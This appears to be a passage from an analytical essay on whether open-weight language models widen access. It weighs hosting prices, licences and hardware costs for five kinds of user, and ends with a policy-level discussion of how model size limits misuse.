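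At the usual price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would be $4.50, leaving the host $10.50. Some hosts charge as little as $9.50, so a large cloud company could probably pay the share and still make a profit, unless the cheapest hosts are selling at a loss. The deals would spread profits a little more widely by moving money from cloud companies to a model developer, but users would gain nothing and might pay more.

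The critics are right that companies with accelerators earn revenue by hosting open models. Their argument is weaker if they conclude that users have gained nothing, because buyers of K3 can choose among many sellers, while a closed model's developer decides who may sell it and at what price. That choice doesn't guarantee low prices. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek kept V4 Pro under the permissive MIT licence and still raised its own peak-hour price by 350%, relying on its lower running costs to keep customers. An open licence lets other hosts undercut the developer only if they can run the model as cheaply.

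### Hosting and small models as routes to wider access

Others accept that few people will ever own suitable hardware but think this matters little. Hegghammer argues that ordinary people will get access to strong open models through shared providers. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* similarly argues that scientists can choose an open-weight model without buying expensive equipment, because several companies offer such models online.

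For an individual, paying Moonshot AI to use Kimi K3 is far cheaper than buying a server to run it. A 500-token question with a 3,000-token answer, including the reasoning, costs just under 5 cents at Moonshot AI's prices. Ten such questions a day cost about $170 a year, while a server that can hold the model costs about $550,000.

People also use closed models through hosted services, so hosting alone is no argument for open release. Open release adds a choice of hosts and the chance to move to one's own machine later. A government can restrict both hosts and customers. On 22 July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering putting Moonshot AI on a trade blacklist. The same day, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused the company of building K3 by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) from Anthropic's Fable, and of obtaining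 Nvidia GB300 servers. Moonshot AI denied it and credited its own design improvements. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the argument that followed in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open models. A ban could force American hosts to drop K3 within days, but it would be much harder to enforce against people who already had the files.

The other optimistic argument is that nobody needs the largest model for long, because a small one catches up in 6 to 12 months. Licences strengthen this argument, because the models people can run at home tend to come with the most legal freedom. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese developers put conditions on their flagship models and leave the small ones almost unrestricted. Alibaba limits large platforms' commercial use of its flagship Qwen3.8 but publishes Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone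 use, change and sell the software. Z.ai uses the equally permissive MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash.

Free small models attract users to developers' paid services, and developers could stop publishing them if that commercial incentive changed. Small models also lag behind the best ones, which puts a programmer who relies on them at a disadvantage when bidding for work against people using this year's best model. They also remain weaker at recalling facts.

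### Six questions to ask of any such claim

Claims about democratisation often combine the quality of one model with the price of another. An advocate says that open models now rival the best closed ones, which is nearly true of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and adds that anyone can run an open model at home, which is true of Llama 3.1 8B. No model yet does both. Asking six questions in order separates the two statements:

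1. Which model? The answer should name a version and a size. "Llama" could mean anything from 1 to 405 billion parameters.
2. At what precision? Published scores usually describe the full-size model. If the person in question can run only a 2-bit file, the scores that count are those of the 2-bit file.
3. For whom? The relevant details are the person's hardware, income, country and technical skill.
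4. For which task? A machine that writes 6 tokens per second can keep up with a reader in a chat but may need days for a long programming job.
5. At what cost? The total should include electricity and the time spent on maintenance, and the comparison should be with the price of the same model from a host.
6. With which freedoms? A person might be able to use a model without being able to inspect it, change it, keep the same version or hide their text from the host.

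Meta says its Muse Spark Open "runs great on new Mac Studios", but that is true only for people who can spend about $43,000 on them. Buyers do get a private copy of the model to keep and modify, which no subscription to a closed model offers.

Judging the claim also requires comparing these answers with what the same person could do if the developer had kept the weights secret. Many people had a capable chatbot before any of these releases, so only the difference counts as an effect of openness.

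### Five kinds of user

The table shows a realistic way for each of five users to reach a strong open model, using prices from late 2026.

| User | Model and place | Precision | Cost | Can keep and change a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a 16 GB laptop | Kimi K3, hosted | Whatever the host uses | $170 a year for ten questions a day | No |
| University group | GLM-5.3 on a rented server | About 4 bits | About $4,500 for 80 hours | Yes |
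| Small firm | Kimi K3, hosted | Whatever the host uses | $24,000 to $58,500 a year for 200 agent jobs each working day | No |
| Government agency with secret data | A model of Kimi K3's size on its own server | Full-size | About $550,000, plus staff and power | Yes |
| Person in a low-income country | Kimi K3, hosted | Whatever the host uses | $170 a year for ten questions a day | No |

**The person with a laptop** cannot usefully run any of the largest models. At 4 bits, a 16 GB machine holds at most about 18 billion parameters, too few even for Qwen3.8-27B. The laptop can run a smaller model offline for drafting text or private notes, and the owner can change that model freely. For harder questions, K3 costs about as much through a host as a cheap subscription. But free and paid closed chatbots already offered this person similar help, so open release adds more sellers to choose from and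 a modest private assistant. It gives this person access to K3 only through a host.

**The university group** gains more, because research often requires access that a hosted service does not provide. Scientists who study how a model works need to read its internal activations, but a host normally returns only text. They may also need to rerun an experiment years later, by which time a closed model's developer may have withdrawn it. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* notes that published weights help but do not guarantee an exact repeat, which can also depend on software, hardware and sampling settings.

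Hardware limits which models the group can study. GLM-5.3 at 4.5 bits fits on eight H100s, which cost about $56 an hour to rent from Azure, so ten eight-hour days cost about $4,500. Some groups can use a public computing centre instead. Kimi K3 needs a bigger server, and a group that shrank it to 2 bits to save money would be studying a version that may behave differently from the one everyone else uses. The Action Plan says that academics often need the training data as well as the weights, but the largest releases leave out the data. A smaller project such as Marin, which publishes its data and training procedures, is more useful than K3 for studying what a model learned from which text.

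**The small firm** should probably rent access for most work. Suppose its staff start 200 agent jobs each working day, or 50,000 a year. At $0.48 to $1.17 per job, hosted K3 would cost $24,000 to $58,500 a year, so a $550,000 server would take 9 to 23 years to pay for itself, even with free electricity. K3's licence requires no special agreement for internal use.

The firm can switch suppliers more easily than a customer of a closed model can. If its host raises prices or performs badly, it can buy the same model elsewhere, although it should test the new host first because the answers may differ. Modifying the model is harder. K3's licence permits further training, but a firm that can't afford to load the model can't afford to train it. Firms that want a model adapted to their own documents will do better with Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on one gaming card and lets them keep confidential files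 on their own premises. The Action Plan's claim about startups therefore holds for independence from a single supplier, but for modification it holds mainly for small models.

The advocates' argument is strongest for **the government agency**. The agency cannot send secret documents to an ordinary commercial host, and half a million dollars is a small sum for a national ministry. It could put a server with eight B300s on an isolated network and run K3 at full size, with no loss from further compression. By LMSYS's figures, the server's memory could hold about 30 simultaneous conversations of 100,000 tokens each. That is enough for a small team, and a larger agency could buy more servers. Closed developers also offer their models inside secure government clouds, but the agency then depends on the developer's terms and schedule, whereas nobody can withdraw a model whose weights it holds.

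The agency's main obstacle is political. Most of the largest open models are Chinese, and an American agency is unlikely to use K3 for secret work while its government is considering sanctions on K3's developer. It could use Meta's Muse Spark Open instead, and a European agency could use Mistral's Large 4. An agency in a country without its own AI developers has to decide whose model to trust, but open weights at least let it test the model at length before using it.

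Open release may benefit people in low-income countries in ways that people in rich countries would not notice. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* points out that some leading closed providers block internet addresses from certain countries, and that people there may be unable to pay by credit card. Open weights are available worldwide, and DeepSeek's R1 family came in sizes from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, so a clinic could pick one that its equipment can run.

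Cost is the greater difficulty. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its annual income per person is below a little over $1,100. Ten questions a day to hosted K3 would take at least 15% of such an income, compared with 0.2% of the median US household's income. Five agent jobs a day, at $0.48 each, would take more than three quarters. A laptop that can run a small model costs most of a year's income. Users also need electricity, an internet connection and a host that accepts local payment methods. A model that answers well in English may also write poorly in their language.

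Sharing a machine helps, within limits. If a hospital bought a 512 GB Mac Studio and ran GLM-5.2 on it day and night at 20 tokens per second, 50 clinicians would each get about 35,000 tokens a day. GLM-5.2 writes about 43,000 tokens for one demanding benchmark task, so each clinician could ask a few short questions but not hand over long jobs. Because the weights are public, a university or telephone company could run a larger shared service, with a bulk price and local payment, without buying access from the developer. This is the strongest argument that open release widens access in poor countries. It depends on somebody local paying for the accelerators, which the biggest cloud companies have installed in only about 30 countries.

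### Size as a barrier to misuse

The cost of running the largest models gives only partial protection against criminal use. Seger and colleagues note that limits on computing power can hinder malicious people from building or modifying large models, and few criminals own a $550,000 server. But an attacker can rent one by the hour, buy hosted access for a few cents a question, or use a compressed or smaller model where that is good enough. Anything that widens access for honest users also widens it for attackers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency linked their low cost largely to freely available hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who illicitly sell access to commercial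 models. It found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw. Open models were therefore making familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and closed models were also reaching criminals. Size still offers some protection when an attacker needs to use the full-size model privately, because that means running it on their own server, beyond the reach of a host that could monitor them and cut them off. This protection is weakest against well-funded groups, such as the state-sponsored ones that, according to the FBI, already use one of these hacking programs.
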